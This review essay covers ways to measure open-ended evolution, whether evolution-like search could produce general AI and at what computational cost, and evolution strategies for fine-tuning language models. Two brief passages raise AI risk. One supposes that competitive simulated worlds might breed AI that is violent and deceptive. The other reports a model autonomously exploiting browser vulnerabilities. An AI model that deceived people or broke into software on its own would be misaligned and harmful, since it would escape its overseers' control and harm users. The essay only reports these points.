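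A standard algorithm that considers the whole row at once turns on too many bad switches, and its expected reward falls without limit. An agent that considers only the first 100 switches can use at most 100 bits, but one that gradually considers more of the row can keep improving indefinitely.

This definition captures improvement, but it needs a reward, which novelty search was designed to avoid. It also covers only bandit problems so far, where actions don't affect later situations.

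### Activity statistics and MODES

Researchers in artificial life were measuring evolving systems long before these definitions. Mark Bedau and Norman Packard developed evolutionary activity statistics, which track components such as genes, whole genotypes or families of species. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics* (1998), Bedau, Snyder and Packard gave each component a counter that goes up by one for every time step it exists, then calculated three numbers.

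- **Diversity** is the number of components that currently exist.
- **Mean activity** is the average of their counters.
- **New activity** adds up the counters that have just passed a threshold and divides the total by the diversity.

Suppose three genotypes have ages of 2, 5 and 11. Diversity is 3 and mean activity is 6. If the threshold is 5, only the middle genotype has just reached it, so new activity is 5/3, or about 1.7.

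The threshold is meant to exclude components that survive by luck. To set it, the researchers run a neutral shadow, a copy of the simulation with the same number of births and deaths at the same times, but in which the individuals that reproduce or die are chosen at random. The threshold is the age beyond which a component probably survives because it is well adapted. Evolution counts as unbounded if new activity stays positive while diversity keeps growing.

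Bedau and colleagues found unbounded evolution in the fossil record but not in Echo, John Holland's simulated world of agents that fight, trade and mate. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can run a neutral shadow of life on Earth, so the researchers assumed that any family that left fossils was well adapted.

The test turned out to be easy to fool. In *Four Steps Toward Open-Ended Evolution* (1999), Maley tried to pass it with toy models. One is a 256 by 256 grid of hosts, each described by a fixed 32-bit string. Each parasite also has 32 bits, and it is fitter the more of them match its host's. Parasites spread to neighbouring hosts, occasionally mutate, and replace parasites that match no better.

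Diversity kept growing and new activity rose, so Maley declared this the first known artificial system with unbounded evolutionary activity. But that classification depended on extrapolation, because the runs ended when the grid was half full and new activity was still below that of the shadow. Parasites also can't do better than match all 32 bits. Maley called the models' success underwhelming and concluded that there must be more to open-ended evolution than the statistics capture.

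*An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (2019) raises a more general problem, that researchers can only count kinds of things they have specified in advance. They often define a huge space of possibilities and start the system in a small part of it, so the system looks open-ended until it has filled the space. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (2022) defends the activity test as the best method available despite its lack of use, but concedes that it can't distinguish traits that build on earlier ones from traits that don't.

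Emily Dolson and colleagues published a broader set of measures, the MODES toolbox, in 2019. It filters out short-lived lineages and then tracks change, novelty, complexity and ecology. Roughly, change is the number of components that weren't there at the last check, novelty is the number that have never appeared before, complexity is that of the most complex component, and ecology is the variety of types living side by side. Separating them is useful because a population that cycles between the same few types scores on change but not on novelty. But researchers still have to choose what counts as a component and how to measure complexity. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) argues that some of the metrics only make sense in Avida, a platform for evolving programs that copy themselves.

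### Language and vision models as judges

Comparing images is one way to measure novelty without first listing the components. *Automating the Search for Artificial Life with Foundation Models* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2024) introduced ASAL, which searches for interesting simulations. It uses CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, to turn each frame of a simulation into a list of numbers. Images that look alike to people tend to get similar lists. A frame's novelty is 1 minus its highest similarity to any earlier frame. If the similarities are 0.70, 0.92 and 0.85, the novelty is 1 − 0.92 = 0.08. The simulation's open-endedness score is the average novelty over many frames.

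Kumar and colleagues used CLIP to score all 262,144 rules in a family of cellular automata, which are grids of squares that switch on or off depending on their neighbours. Conway's Game of Life scored in the top 5 percent, which is encouraging, but about 13,000 rules did. When they searched using raw pixels instead, the top rule settled down, while the top rule from the CLIP search kept changing. They measured this change with CLIP, however, so the comparison is circular. In a separate test on other simulations, they judged by eye that CLIP produced more meaningful variety than pixels did.

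ASAL checks for novelty but not learnability, so a slideshow of unrelated photos would probably score very well, much like the television with the remote control. Kumar and colleagues left one very flexible type of simulation out of the search because they suspected it might not produce meaningful structure.

In *Guiding Evolution of Artificial Life Using Vision-Language Models* (2025), the model Gemma 3 also proposes what the simulation should look like next. This raised the average novelty score by 0.009 ± 0.004. It is unclear whether a viewer would notice such a small gain.

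Language models can judge both pictures and ideas. In *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026), GPT-5 rates each attempt by a machine-learning agent against all of the agent's earlier attempts, on a five-point scale. For example, adjusting the learning rate counts as routine, while switching from one model to a combination of several counts as exploratory. Human annotators use the same scale, and their ratings serve as the reference. Rating attempts this way is better than relying only on the distance between two texts, which can make an old idea in new words look original.

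*TerraLingua* (2026) simulates a whole society of agents run by language models. They gather food, reproduce, die and leave behind texts that later agents can read and change. A separate language model, the AI Anthropologist, analyses the records without influencing the simulation. For the society to count as open-ended, its agents must keep earlier innovations and build on them, not just produce unconnected new ones. The analysis found cooperative norms, attempts at governance and branching families of texts. But both the agents and the Anthropologist learned from human writing, so the agents may be repeating social patterns found there, which the Anthropologist can easily recognise.

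### Can any test settle the question?

No experiment can confirm that a process will never end. Sigaud and colleagues suggest plotting the number of new goals an agent discovers and extrapolating the curve. If it flattens towards a constant, the agent isn't open-ended. But the flattening may come late. For example, one process might find a new thing at every step for ever, while another starts at the same rate but slows as it approaches a ceiling of 1,000. After 100 steps, they would have found 100 and about 95 things, a difference that would be hard to detect in noisy data.

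Biological evolution has the same problem, since the number of molecules on Earth limits the number of species. Maley therefore requires unbounded diversity only while a system is still growing. Hughes and colleagues make a similar concession by using a finite horizon in their definition. This is sensible because people can check whether a system is open-ended for a particular observer over, say, a month.

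Hughes and colleagues also answer the objection that whether a system counts as open-ended depends on the observer. They argue that the question becomes objective once you fix the observer, and that you can test how well people predict a system's next artifacts. They add that all reasonable observers might eventually agree if their predictions approached Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every computable explanation and favours the simple ones. This second answer is less convincing, because such an observer would in time work out the rules of a deterministic simulation and find little in it surprising, like the oracle that knows perfect play at Go.

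When a model acts as the observer, its training determines which differences it can detect. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this and use CLIP as a stand-in for a human viewer. A judge with human taste is suitable if the aim is to interest people, but it may miss differences that were not useful in its training. The problem is worse when the same model also guides the search, because the observer is then part of the system being judged. A fairer test would use people, or at least a different model, to judge the results.

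Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham went further in 2023 and argued that trying to quantify open-endedness misses the point. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) repeats their main argument, that an open-ended system eventually moves outside the current model of its behaviour, and so outside any measure based on that model. Hughes and colleagues disagree, and their observer updates its model as new artifacts arrive. But the loss has to stay fixed from the start, so a new kind of artifact could still differ in ways that the loss ignores.

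Stepney and Hickinbotham still see a use for measurement. They recommend starting with general measures, then designing specific ones for whatever a system produces, to understand the mechanism behind it. They did this for a simulated chemistry in which molecules evolved defences against parasites. The method can't rank two systems on a common scale, and it needs people to keep watching and recognise when their measures have stopped being useful.

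## Could a search like evolution produce general AI, and at what cost?

Some researchers hope that an open-ended process will produce general AI, which roughly means AI at least as smart as people. Their main evidence is the human mind, which evolution produced without aiming at it. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) breaks this argument into steps.

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
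2. If it did, then human intelligence is not extraordinarily hard for an evolutionary process to produce.
3. Computers will before long be fast enough to repeat the selection that nature carried out.
4. So running evolutionary algorithms will before long produce human-level AI.

Steps 2 and 3 are the doubtful ones. The roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers have defended a looser version of the argument that omits step 3. In this version, if blind evolution could produce general intelligence, clever engineers probably can too, by whatever method. That may well be true, but it depends on confidence in engineers, and someone with enough of that confidence hardly needs evolution as evidence.

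### AI-generating algorithms

*AI-GAs* (Clune, 2019) turned the argument into a research programme. On what Clune calls the manual path, researchers invent the parts of an intelligent machine, such as kinds of memory or ways of exploring, one by one, and eventually have to make dozens or hundreds of them work together. An AI-generating algorithm, or AI-GA, would learn the parts instead, using an approach with three pillars.

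- **Learned architectures.** A search designs the wiring of the neural network. By 2019, automated searches had already found networks that beat hand-designed ones at recognising images.
- **Learned learning algorithms.** An outer search adjusts a network until it is good at picking up new tasks. In one version, the finished network learns a new task through changes in its activity alone, while its parameters stay fixed.
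- **Generated environments.** A program invents the tasks or worlds in which the network learns, and makes them harder as it improves. Clune considers this pillar the hardest and the least studied.

Clune gives two reasons to expect this approach to work. The first is that learned parts have tended to replace hand-made ones in machine learning. For example, computer vision relied on hand-designed detectors for edges and textures until around 2012, when networks that learned their own detectors overtook them. The second is evolution, which he says makes this "the only approach that we are certain can work".

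Clune thinks selecting directly for intelligence would not work. He borrows an example from Stanley and Lehman, in which someone breeds bacteria for their scores on IQ tests. Every bacterium scores zero, so the scores can't guide selection until something about as clever as a child already exists. Clune would rather have the algorithm keep producing new challenges along with agents that can solve them, much as gazelles created an opportunity for cheetahs. General AI might then emerge as the solution to one of the challenges. But he admits he doesn't know how to score the program that invents the challenges, so a major part of the plan is missing.

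Clune also insists that AI-GAs are not an "evolutionary approach", because gradient descent could also run the outer search. Evolution produced intelligence through a blind outer search, but an AI-GA could use a quite different kind of search.

He warns that the designer of an AI-GA would have less control over its values than someone who builds a machine piece by piece. A simulated world of ruthless competition might reward violence and deception, and it might also be the fastest way to get results. The first person to combine the right ingredients might not realize what they had made until afterwards.

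### Does superhuman AI have to be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues reach a similar programme by a different argument. They define artificial superhuman intelligence as a system that does a wide range of tasks at a level no human can match. People and societies keep inventing things and adding to what they know, so a system that surpasses them must be able to do that too. They don't expect this ability to come from a fixed dataset, because a system training on one eventually finds nothing new in it. Larger datasets only delay this, and good text and images may soon run out.

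Hughes and colleagues concede that some enormous dataset could in principle contain everything such a system needs, but they argue that nobody could efficiently collect it in advance. To learn from records alone how to make discoveries, a model would need full accounts of how people got from one idea to the next, and people seldom write these down. They propose that the system gather its own data the way scientists do, by forming hypotheses and testing them.

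The step from "superhuman" to "open-ended" is weaker than it looks, because a system could beat every human at every task people do today and then stop improving. The argument also concerns what the finished system can do, not how to make it. A network trained by gradient descent could form and test hypotheses without any evolutionary search. Hughes and colleagues accept this, and list both reinforcement learning and evolutionary algorithms as possible routes.

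In 2024 they also expected progress from scaling up on passive data to level off soon, and named planning as a weakness of language models. Planning is now a much less convincing example. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, broke into six versions of the Firefox browser on its own for about $1,000 each, by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. But current models also learn by trial and error, so their success doesn't show how far passive data alone would have taken them.

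### The cost of repeating evolution

Researchers estimate the computation such a search would need by multiplying three numbers: how many neurons or animals were alive at one time, how many operations (single additions or multiplications) per second a computer would need to imitate each one, and how many seconds evolution took.

Shulman and Bostrom start with 10¹⁹ insects and assume that each has 100,000 neurons, a deliberately high estimate. They multiply the result by ten to cover all other animals. Simulating a neuron might take about one operation per second if the model lumps many neurons together, or about 10¹⁰ if it is very detailed.

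In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) asks when "transformative" AI, with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, will become affordable. She assumes that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode's (a tiny worm), because very small animals are so numerous.

| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Alive at one time | 10²⁵ neurons | 10²¹ animals |
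| Operations per second for each | 1 to 10¹⁰ | 10⁴ |
| Duration in seconds | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| Total operations | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴¹ |

Shulman and Bostrom estimate that a computer would need to perform 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second to run a billion years of evolution in one year. Multiplying by the roughly 3 × 10⁷ seconds in a year gives the total number of operations. The low end seems to be an error, since their own inputs give 10²⁵ × 10⁹ = 10³⁴ operations per second. With that correction, their lowest total is close to Cotra's.

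Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites a *New York Times* estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations. That is about twice the figure for Grok 4, which Epoch AI had earlier listed as the largest known training run. The 10⁴¹ estimate for evolution is about a hundred trillion times larger. By Cotra's figures, all the animals alive at one time performed 10²⁵ operations per second, so training GPT-6 Astra used about as many operations as 100 seconds of evolution.

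Cotra estimates that a human brain performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second and takes 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to go from birth to peak productivity. Simulating one person to that age would therefore take 10²⁴ operations, and GPT-6 Astra's training budget is enough for about 1,000 such simulations. An evolutionary search with 100 candidates per generation would use up that budget in ten generations.

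The computation used in a training run has grown about fivefold each year since 2020, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a single run would reach 10⁴¹ operations in about 20 years. New AI computing capacity has grown more slowly, by about 2.5 times a year since 2024 according to Bogaart and colleagues, and at that rate reaching 10⁴¹ operations would take 35 years. Either pace would be very hard to keep up for so long.

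These totals cover only the animals' brains, not the world they evolved in. *A concern about the "evolutionary anchor" of Ajeya Cotra's report* (Sempere, 2022) objects that Cotra leaves out the computation needed to simulate that world. Jennifer Lin makes the same criticism and adds that evolution had a vast range of possible brain designs to search. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the critics' figures. Sempere's range from 5 × 10²⁷ to at least 4 × 10²⁹ additional operations, which makes no difference to a total of 10⁴¹. A blogger called meanderingmoose got 10⁶⁰ by assuming a simulation of the whole Earth down to its molecules.

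The true figure depends on how realistic the simulated world has to be, which nobody knows. Ahuja and Schmidt set out to improve on Sempere's estimate and gave up after about 20 hours. Using robots in the real world would avoid the computation needed for a simulation, but they would have to run in real time, as animals do. Shulman and Bostrom think that repeating the important developments this way might take millions of years.

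### Was evolution's success likely?

Even a computer that could repeat evolution might not produce intelligence, because intelligence may have evolved on Earth only by luck. Whether intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, every civilisation that exists will find that evolution produced it. Because this observation is the same in both cases, no civilisation can use it to work out which case is true. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect.

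Philosophers disagree about how to reason in this situation. The argument above fits the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of the observers who actually exist. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour theories on which more observers like you exist. Since there would be about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ times as many civilisations if intelligence evolved easily, the self-indication assumption makes easy evolution overwhelmingly likely, almost regardless of the fossil evidence. It would also make you certain that the universe contains infinitely many people like you, provided you initially gave that idea any probability above zero. It therefore seems unwise to rest the case for AI on this assumption.

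Abilities that evolved more than once are better evidence, since the selection effect only guarantees that they evolved in our own ancestors. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a small wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Its descendants include octopuses, crows and elephants, which separately developed complex learning and tool use. Getting from a simple nervous system to a fairly clever animal therefore can't be extremely unlikely on Earth. But nervous systems like theirs evolved only once, as did human-level intelligence, so either could still have required extraordinary luck.

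The timing of evolution also suggests how many hard steps intelligence required. Suppose it requires *n* hard steps in a row, each normally taking longer than a planet stays habitable. Of the rare planets that complete them all in time, about *f*ⁿ do so within a fraction *f* of the habitable period. Humans appeared after roughly 4.4 of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, so *f* is about 0.8. With 7 hard steps, 0.8⁷, or 21 percent, of successful planets would finish this early. With 20 steps, only about 1 percent would. So there were probably only a few hard steps, and the model implies with high confidence that at most one occurred in the 6 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

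However, we can infer very little from this about how hard each step was. A step that normally takes a trillion years and one that takes vastly longer would leave the same record on planets where they happened early by luck. For AI, it matters more which steps were hard. If the unlikely step was the origin of life, programmers can skip it. If it was the first workable neuron, they may have copied the solution already, unless their simplified neurons leave out something important. If they can neither skip nor copy the step, a search might need many simulated planets to succeed once. Ege Erdil would raise Cotra's estimate by up to a factor of a million to allow for such luck, to a maximum of 10⁴⁷.

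### How much cheaper could a designed search be?

Evolution was a very inefficient way to produce intelligence, mainly because it wasn't directed at intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom point out that much of natural selection acted on other traits, such as those involved in the continuing competition between parasites and immune systems. A better brain also uses more energy and takes longer to mature, so selection often works against it. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal, whereas a program could learn to avoid them. Programmers can also replace survival, which is a noisy test of intelligence, with a series of increasingly difficult tests.

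Cotra adds that natural populations were probably far larger than the search required, since their size depended on the available food and space. In her formula, cutting the population from 10²¹ to 10⁷ would close the entire gap to GPT-6 Astra if the animals stayed as simple as worms. With human-sized brains, a population of 10⁷ would require 10³⁸ operations over the same period. Rare useful mutations also arise less often in smaller populations, so the search might take longer, which would offset part of the reduction in computation.

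Clune predicts that researchers will learn what made evolution work and reproduce it with many orders of magnitude less computation. Nobody can calculate the saving. Shulman and Bostrom say it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and they doubt that it would be enough for step 3 to hold. The gap was far larger when they wrote in 2012, because the fastest supercomputer performed only 10¹⁶ operations per second. Even now, a saving of 5 orders of magnitude would leave Cotra's version needing a billion times more computation than is feasible, while with a saving of 25 it would need very little.

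Cotra herself doubts that evolution is the best guide and gives this estimate only 10 percent of the weight among six. She thinks it about 90 percent likely that 10⁴¹ operations or fewer would be enough, even with the methods of 2020. One of her reasons is that AI had already learned to recognise objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used. But many of those systems learned by gradient descent, so they are good evidence that AI can need less computation than evolution did, and much weaker evidence that an evolutionary search can.

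### Gradient training and the role of language models

The strongest objection is that gradient descent got much further first. The most capable systems of late 2026 are large networks trained by gradient descent on human writing and then on rewards, and no system that evolved from scratch comes close to them. One of these networks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored a record 174 in November on Epoch AI's index for comparing models, above what the earlier trend predicted.

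This is partly because gradient descent gets more information than evolutionary search. An evolutionary search may run a candidate through its whole life to get one score, while gradient descent gets a correction for every parameter from each batch of text. Training on human writing also means that a model doesn't have to rediscover language, mathematics and science, which took people thousands of years to develop after their brains had evolved.

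Marius Hobbhahn considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would cut the weight of Cotra's evolution estimate from 10 to 3 percent. Eliezer Yudkowsky would discard her biological comparisons altogether. Both doubt that evolution is a good guide, but they expected powerful AI sooner than Cotra did.

Defenders of open-ended search reply that language models overcome two of its earlier weaknesses. Changing random characters in a program usually breaks it, whereas a language model can write a sensible variation. Earlier searches also had no good way to tell interesting results from merely different ones. Hughes and colleagues argued in 2024 that language models have learned what people find interesting, so they can both produce new candidates and choose which to pursue. They thought that only a few steps might remain before systems combining language models with this kind of search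 became open-ended.

This is a good reason to try again. A search that starts from a language model doesn't have to repeat a billion years of evolution, so the estimate of 10⁴¹ operations doesn't apply to it. But evolution also doesn't show that such a search will work, because nature had nothing comparable to start from. The language model is the search's best component, and it was trained by gradient descent on human writing, so it may steer the search away from ideas that people wouldn't recognise as promising.

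It is also hard to say which of Clune's two paths has been winning. He expected hand-built systems to stay ahead for a while and AI-GAs to reach general AI first, though he was very unsure. Today's language models fit neither description neatly. People created their basic design, and companies use a great deal of computing power to test which training recipes work best, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But the models learned most of their abilities, and they can pick up a new task from a few examples, much as Clune's second pillar requires. Clune allowed for this in 2019, when he wrote that a manual path with only a few simple building blocks would start to look like an AI-GA. That is reasonable, but it makes his prediction hard to prove wrong.

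Clune now pursues the idea at Recursive, while Stanley has recently criticised gradient descent itself. In 2025 he, Clune, Lehman and Akarsh Kumar compared the Picbreeder network that draws the skull with one trained by gradient descent to draw the same picture. The Picbreeder network was much better organised internally, and changing a single parameter could open or close the skull's mouth. In the other network, such changes mostly distorted the picture. The researchers suspect that large models are similarly disorganised and that this limits their creativity and their ability to keep learning. But both networks were tiny, and large models have kept improving.

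## Can large neural networks be trained without gradients?

Evolution strategies (ES) estimate the gradient from a batch of scores, which provides some of the information that an evolutionary search normally lacks. In 2025 researchers began using ES to adjust language models with billions of parameters. Several groups have since compared it with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method in which the model writes several answers to the same question and gradient descent makes the better-than-average ones more likely.

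### How scores can replace the gradient

Evolution strategies (ES) makes *N* copies of a network, adds random noise to every parameter of each copy, and scores the copies. It then moves the original network's parameters in the direction of the noise added to high-scoring copies and away from the noise added to low-scoring ones.

Let μ be the original parameters, *f* the score, σ the size of the noise and ε a random draw from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The smoothed score is the average score of all possible noisy copies, J(μ) = E[*f*(μ + σε)]. To see how it changes with μ, write it as an integral over all possible networks *x*:

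J(μ) = ∫ *f*(*x*) *p*(*x* − μ) d*x*

Here *p* is the density of the noise, a bell curve of width σ. Moving μ slides the bell curve along and leaves *f* alone, so only *p* needs differentiating. Its derivative with respect to μ is *p* × (*x* − μ)/σ², which equals *p* × ε/σ. This gives

∇J(μ) = E[ε × *f*(μ + σε)] / σ

In practice, ES averages noise times score over the *N* copies and divides by σ.

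The function *f*(*x*) = −(*x* − 3)² is highest at *x* = 3. At a starting point of *x* = 0 with σ = 1, noise of +1 gives a score of −4, and noise of −1 gives −16. The gradient estimate is (1 × (−4) + (−1) × (−16))/2 = 6, which equals the true gradient, −2 × (0 − 3).

The exact match depends on the noise being symmetric. If the draws had been +1 and +0.5, the scores would be −4 and −6.25 and the estimate would be about −3.6, which has the wrong sign. Subtracting the average score changes the scores to +1.125 and −1.125, and the estimate becomes 0.28, which is too small but has the right sign. Current versions therefore use z-scores, which subtract the average and divide by the standard deviation.

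ES also works when *f* has no useful derivative. Suppose the score is 1 above *x* = 3 and 0 below it. At *x* = 2 the derivative is zero, but the smoothed score rises from 0.16 there to 0.31 at *x* = 2.5, so ES increases *x*. Reinforcement learning avoids the same problem by randomising the network's choices instead of its parameters.

ES doesn't need gradients as input, but it often climbs nearly the same objective as gradient descent, with the score averaged over noisy copies of the network. It is therefore still vulnerable to deceptive objectives. In the maze from the novelty search experiments, ES would follow the score into the dead end unless its noise were large enough to produce a robot that takes the real route. The averaging does favour networks that still work when their parameters change a little.

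### From NEAT to OpenAI and Uber

Earlier neuroevolution mostly worked on small networks. NEAT, from 2002, numbers every connection it adds so crossover can match corresponding parts of differently shaped networks. It also groups similar networks into species that compete mainly among themselves, which gives new structures time to improve before they have to compete with established ones. On a standard test, balancing two poles on a cart without their speeds as input, NEAT needed about 33,000 evaluations, a fifth as many as the best earlier method.

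In 2017 Tim Salimans and colleagues at OpenAI used evolution strategies (ES) to train deep networks to play Atari games and control simulated bodies, with results comparable to those of reinforcement learning. The method ran easily on more than a thousand processors, which trained a simulated humanoid to walk in ten minutes. Each processor only had to send its score, because the others could recreate its random changes to the network's weights from a shared random-number generator.

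The same year, Felipe Such and colleagues at Uber evolved networks with over four million parameters using a genetic algorithm that did not estimate a gradient. It copied the best networks, added noise and repeated. The algorithm did well on several Atari games, but plain random search also did well on some of them.

Language models were about a thousand times larger, and most researchers thought evolution strategies (ES) could not scale that far. In 2019 Anirudh Vemula and colleagues calculated that the difficulty of searching over parameters grows with the square of their number. People who tried ES on language models usually restricted it to a small part of the model, such as a last layer with 325 parameters.

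### Tuning whole language models

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, reported the first successful use of evolution strategies on all the parameters of billion-parameter language models. They used only 30 noisy copies per update. To save memory, their program adds noise to the model one layer at a time, scores it, and then recreates the same noise to subtract it. It does not need to store the intermediate results that gradient descent requires.

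The main test was Countdown, in which the model has to reach a target number from a few given ones, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. ES beat GRPO on all seven models, which had between 0.5 and 8 billion parameters. The researchers used the same ES settings for every model but tuned GRPO separately for each.

In *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on two of these models with a different GRPO program and got the opposite result. The table gives percent accuracy on Countdown, with Qiu and colleagues' results under 2025 and Abdi and colleagues' under 2026.

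| Model | GRPO, 2025 | ES, 2025 | GRPO, 2026 | ES, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 14.8 | 37.3 | 56.4 | 53.0 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 14.5 | 16.8 | 37.6 | 15.2 |

On the Llama model, ES did about equally well in both studies, while GRPO scored more than twice as high in the second as in the first, so much of ES's original advantage on these small models probably came from a weak GRPO baseline. Later claims are more modest. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (2026), from Cognizant, where Qiu works, describes ES as competitive with reinforcement learning on mathematics.

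Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared ES with GRPO on four tasks, using the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. After 300 updates, ES scored higher on all four tasks, including 78.6 versus 74.5 percent on Countdown, but by their count it had used about 11 times as much computation. After 100 updates, with 3.7 times the computation, it scored higher on three. ES therefore saves memory but not necessarily computing time. *Cooperative Coevolution for Resource-Constrained Agentic LLM Post-Training* (2026) also describes standard ES as computationally intensive, and *Agentic ESOpt* (2026) rates it below reinforcement learning for tasks with a single reply.

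### EGGROLL

Ordinary ES is slow partly because it uses graphics chips inefficiently. These chips are fast when they multiply many inputs by the same matrix, but in ordinary ES every copy of the network has its own slightly different matrices, so the chip spends most of its time fetching them from memory. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues, 2025) introduces EGGROLL, which avoids this problem by using noise with a simple structure.

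For a matrix *M* with *m* rows and *n* columns, ordinary ES draws *mn* random numbers per copy. EGGROLL draws two thin matrices, *A* (*m* by *r*) and *B* (*n* by *r*), and multiplies them to get the noise *E* = *AB*ᵀ/√*r*, so it stores only (*m* + *n*)*r* numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and *r* = 1, that is 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

1. Each worker draws its own *A* and *B*.
2. It scores the network with *M* + σ*E* in place of *M*. The chip multiplies all the copies' inputs by the shared *M* together, then adds a cheap correction for each copy.
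3. The workers send one another their scores and recreate one another's noise.
4. They all add the average of score times *E*, multiplied by a step size, to *M*.

Although each copy's noise is very restricted, the summed update from at least 4,096 copies with *r* = 1 can change the example matrix in any way. For billion-parameter models with large populations, EGGROLL trains about a hundred times faster than ordinary ES. It reaches up to 91 percent of the speed of running the model on the same hardware without training.

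This speed let Sarkar and colleagues train a language model from scratch with up to 1,048,576 copies per update, whereas OpenAI had used at most 1,440 in 2017. The model was a recurrent network, which reads text one piece at a time and carries a memory forward, and it used only 8-bit integers in its calculations. It reached an error of 3.40 bits per byte, compared with 3.58 for a transformer (the usual design for language models) trained by backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients.

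That is an achievement, because gradients are awkward to use in a network that works only with integers. But the comparison doesn't show that ES trains networks better than gradient descent, because the two networks had different designs and the transformer was trained with plain gradient descent, not the more refined versions that companies use. Both models were also weak. The small models in Recursive's NanoChat test got down to about 0.91, though on different text. ES also takes much more computation. The largest run used only 16 pieces of text per update, so on average at least 65,536 copies of the network had to read each piece, while gradient descent needs one forward and one backward pass.

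### Why 30 copies can be enough

Sarkar and colleagues found that training from scratch needs large populations, whereas tuning a trained model works with a population of 30. The second result is surprising because a random change to 7 billion parameters points almost entirely in useless directions, and averaging 30 such changes doesn't help much. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox* that an update moves about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions for every unit in the useful one.

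This does little harm if the irrelevant directions are flat. On a hillside that rises to the north and is level from east to west, a walker who goes one metre north and 15,000 metres east still gains height. Tuning a language model seems to be similar. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, showed that adjusting a small number of combined parameters can work as well as adjusting all of them. Liang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *The Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning*, attribute the small populations to this kind of structure, in which the score curves in only a few directions. Cognizant's *Blessing of Dimensionality in LLM Fine-tuning* adds that larger models have fewer such directions. *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) describes a related pattern, in which a trained model is densely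 surrounded by versions that do better at some task.

A parent model can improve even if none of its randomly changed copies is better than it is. Dailey and colleagues tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on small Sudoku puzzles, and the parent kept improving even though all 30 copies scored worse than it did for most of the run. With so many parameters, the random changes all have nearly the same length, so each copy's score drops by about the same amount from moving too far. Subtracting the average score removes this shared loss and leaves the differences between good and bad directions.

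Their simplified model gives the expected gain from one update as

gain ≈ α*c*‖*g*‖ − α² tr(*Q*)/2*N*

where α is the step size, ‖*g*‖ is the steepness of the score, *c* is the correlation between a copy's score and how far it moved uphill, and tr(*Q*) is the sum of the downward curvature over all directions. A larger population shrinks only the second term, so once that term is small, more copies add almost nothing. In the Sudoku run this happened at about 30. With α at half the noise size and *N* = 30, as in these runs, the curvature costs the updated model only 1/120 of what it costs a noisy copy. That is why the parent can improve while every copy gets worse.

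Reducing the noise tenfold produced some copies that beat the parent, but the model learned more slowly because small, erratic jumps in the score hid the differences between the copies. Moving towards only the best of the 30 copies also worked less well than averaging.

Sarkar and colleagues offer linearisation as another explanation. Over a short enough distance, any smooth score is close to a straight slope, which is easier to estimate from a few samples than a jagged one. They prove that for many kinds of score, the ES update approaches the true gradient if the noise shrinks faster than 1/√*d* as the number of parameters *d* grows. Linearisation can't fully explain the Sudoku run, where the noise was large enough for curvature to make every copy worse.

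The number of copies needed also depends on the model and the score. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, tuned three Qwen models on school mathematics. Cutting the population from 64 to 16 lowered the final reward by 0.035 for the 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by only 0.003 for the 3-billion-parameter one. Cho and Han, in *Reward-Aware Population Scaling of Evolutionary Strategies in LLM Fine-Tuning*, point out that ES can work with *N* = 1 if the score is based on the probability the model gives to the right answer. ES often needs about 30 copies if the score only counts right and wrong answers, partly because copies that get the same number right provide no information.

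### Drift and forgetting

This sideways movement accumulates over training. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and repeatedly tested it on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short descriptions. With ES, Countdown accuracy levelled off after about 200 updates, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling, to about 10 percent below its best. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed stable. After 500 updates, the ES model had moved about 1,000 times as far from its starting parameters as the GRPO model. GRPO had left roughly 95 percent of the parameters almost unchanged, while ES had changed nearly all of them.

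Hoy and colleagues explain the distance as a random walk. If no direction mattered, the expected squared distance after *T* updates would be α²*Td*/*N*. For their model, with α = 0.00075, *T* = 100, *d* = 4.02 billion and *N* = 30, the formula gives a distance of 87. They measured 87.3, against 1.0 for GRPO, so nearly all of the movement was noise rather than learning. The formula suggests that using four times as many copies would halve the drift, but this would take four times the compute.

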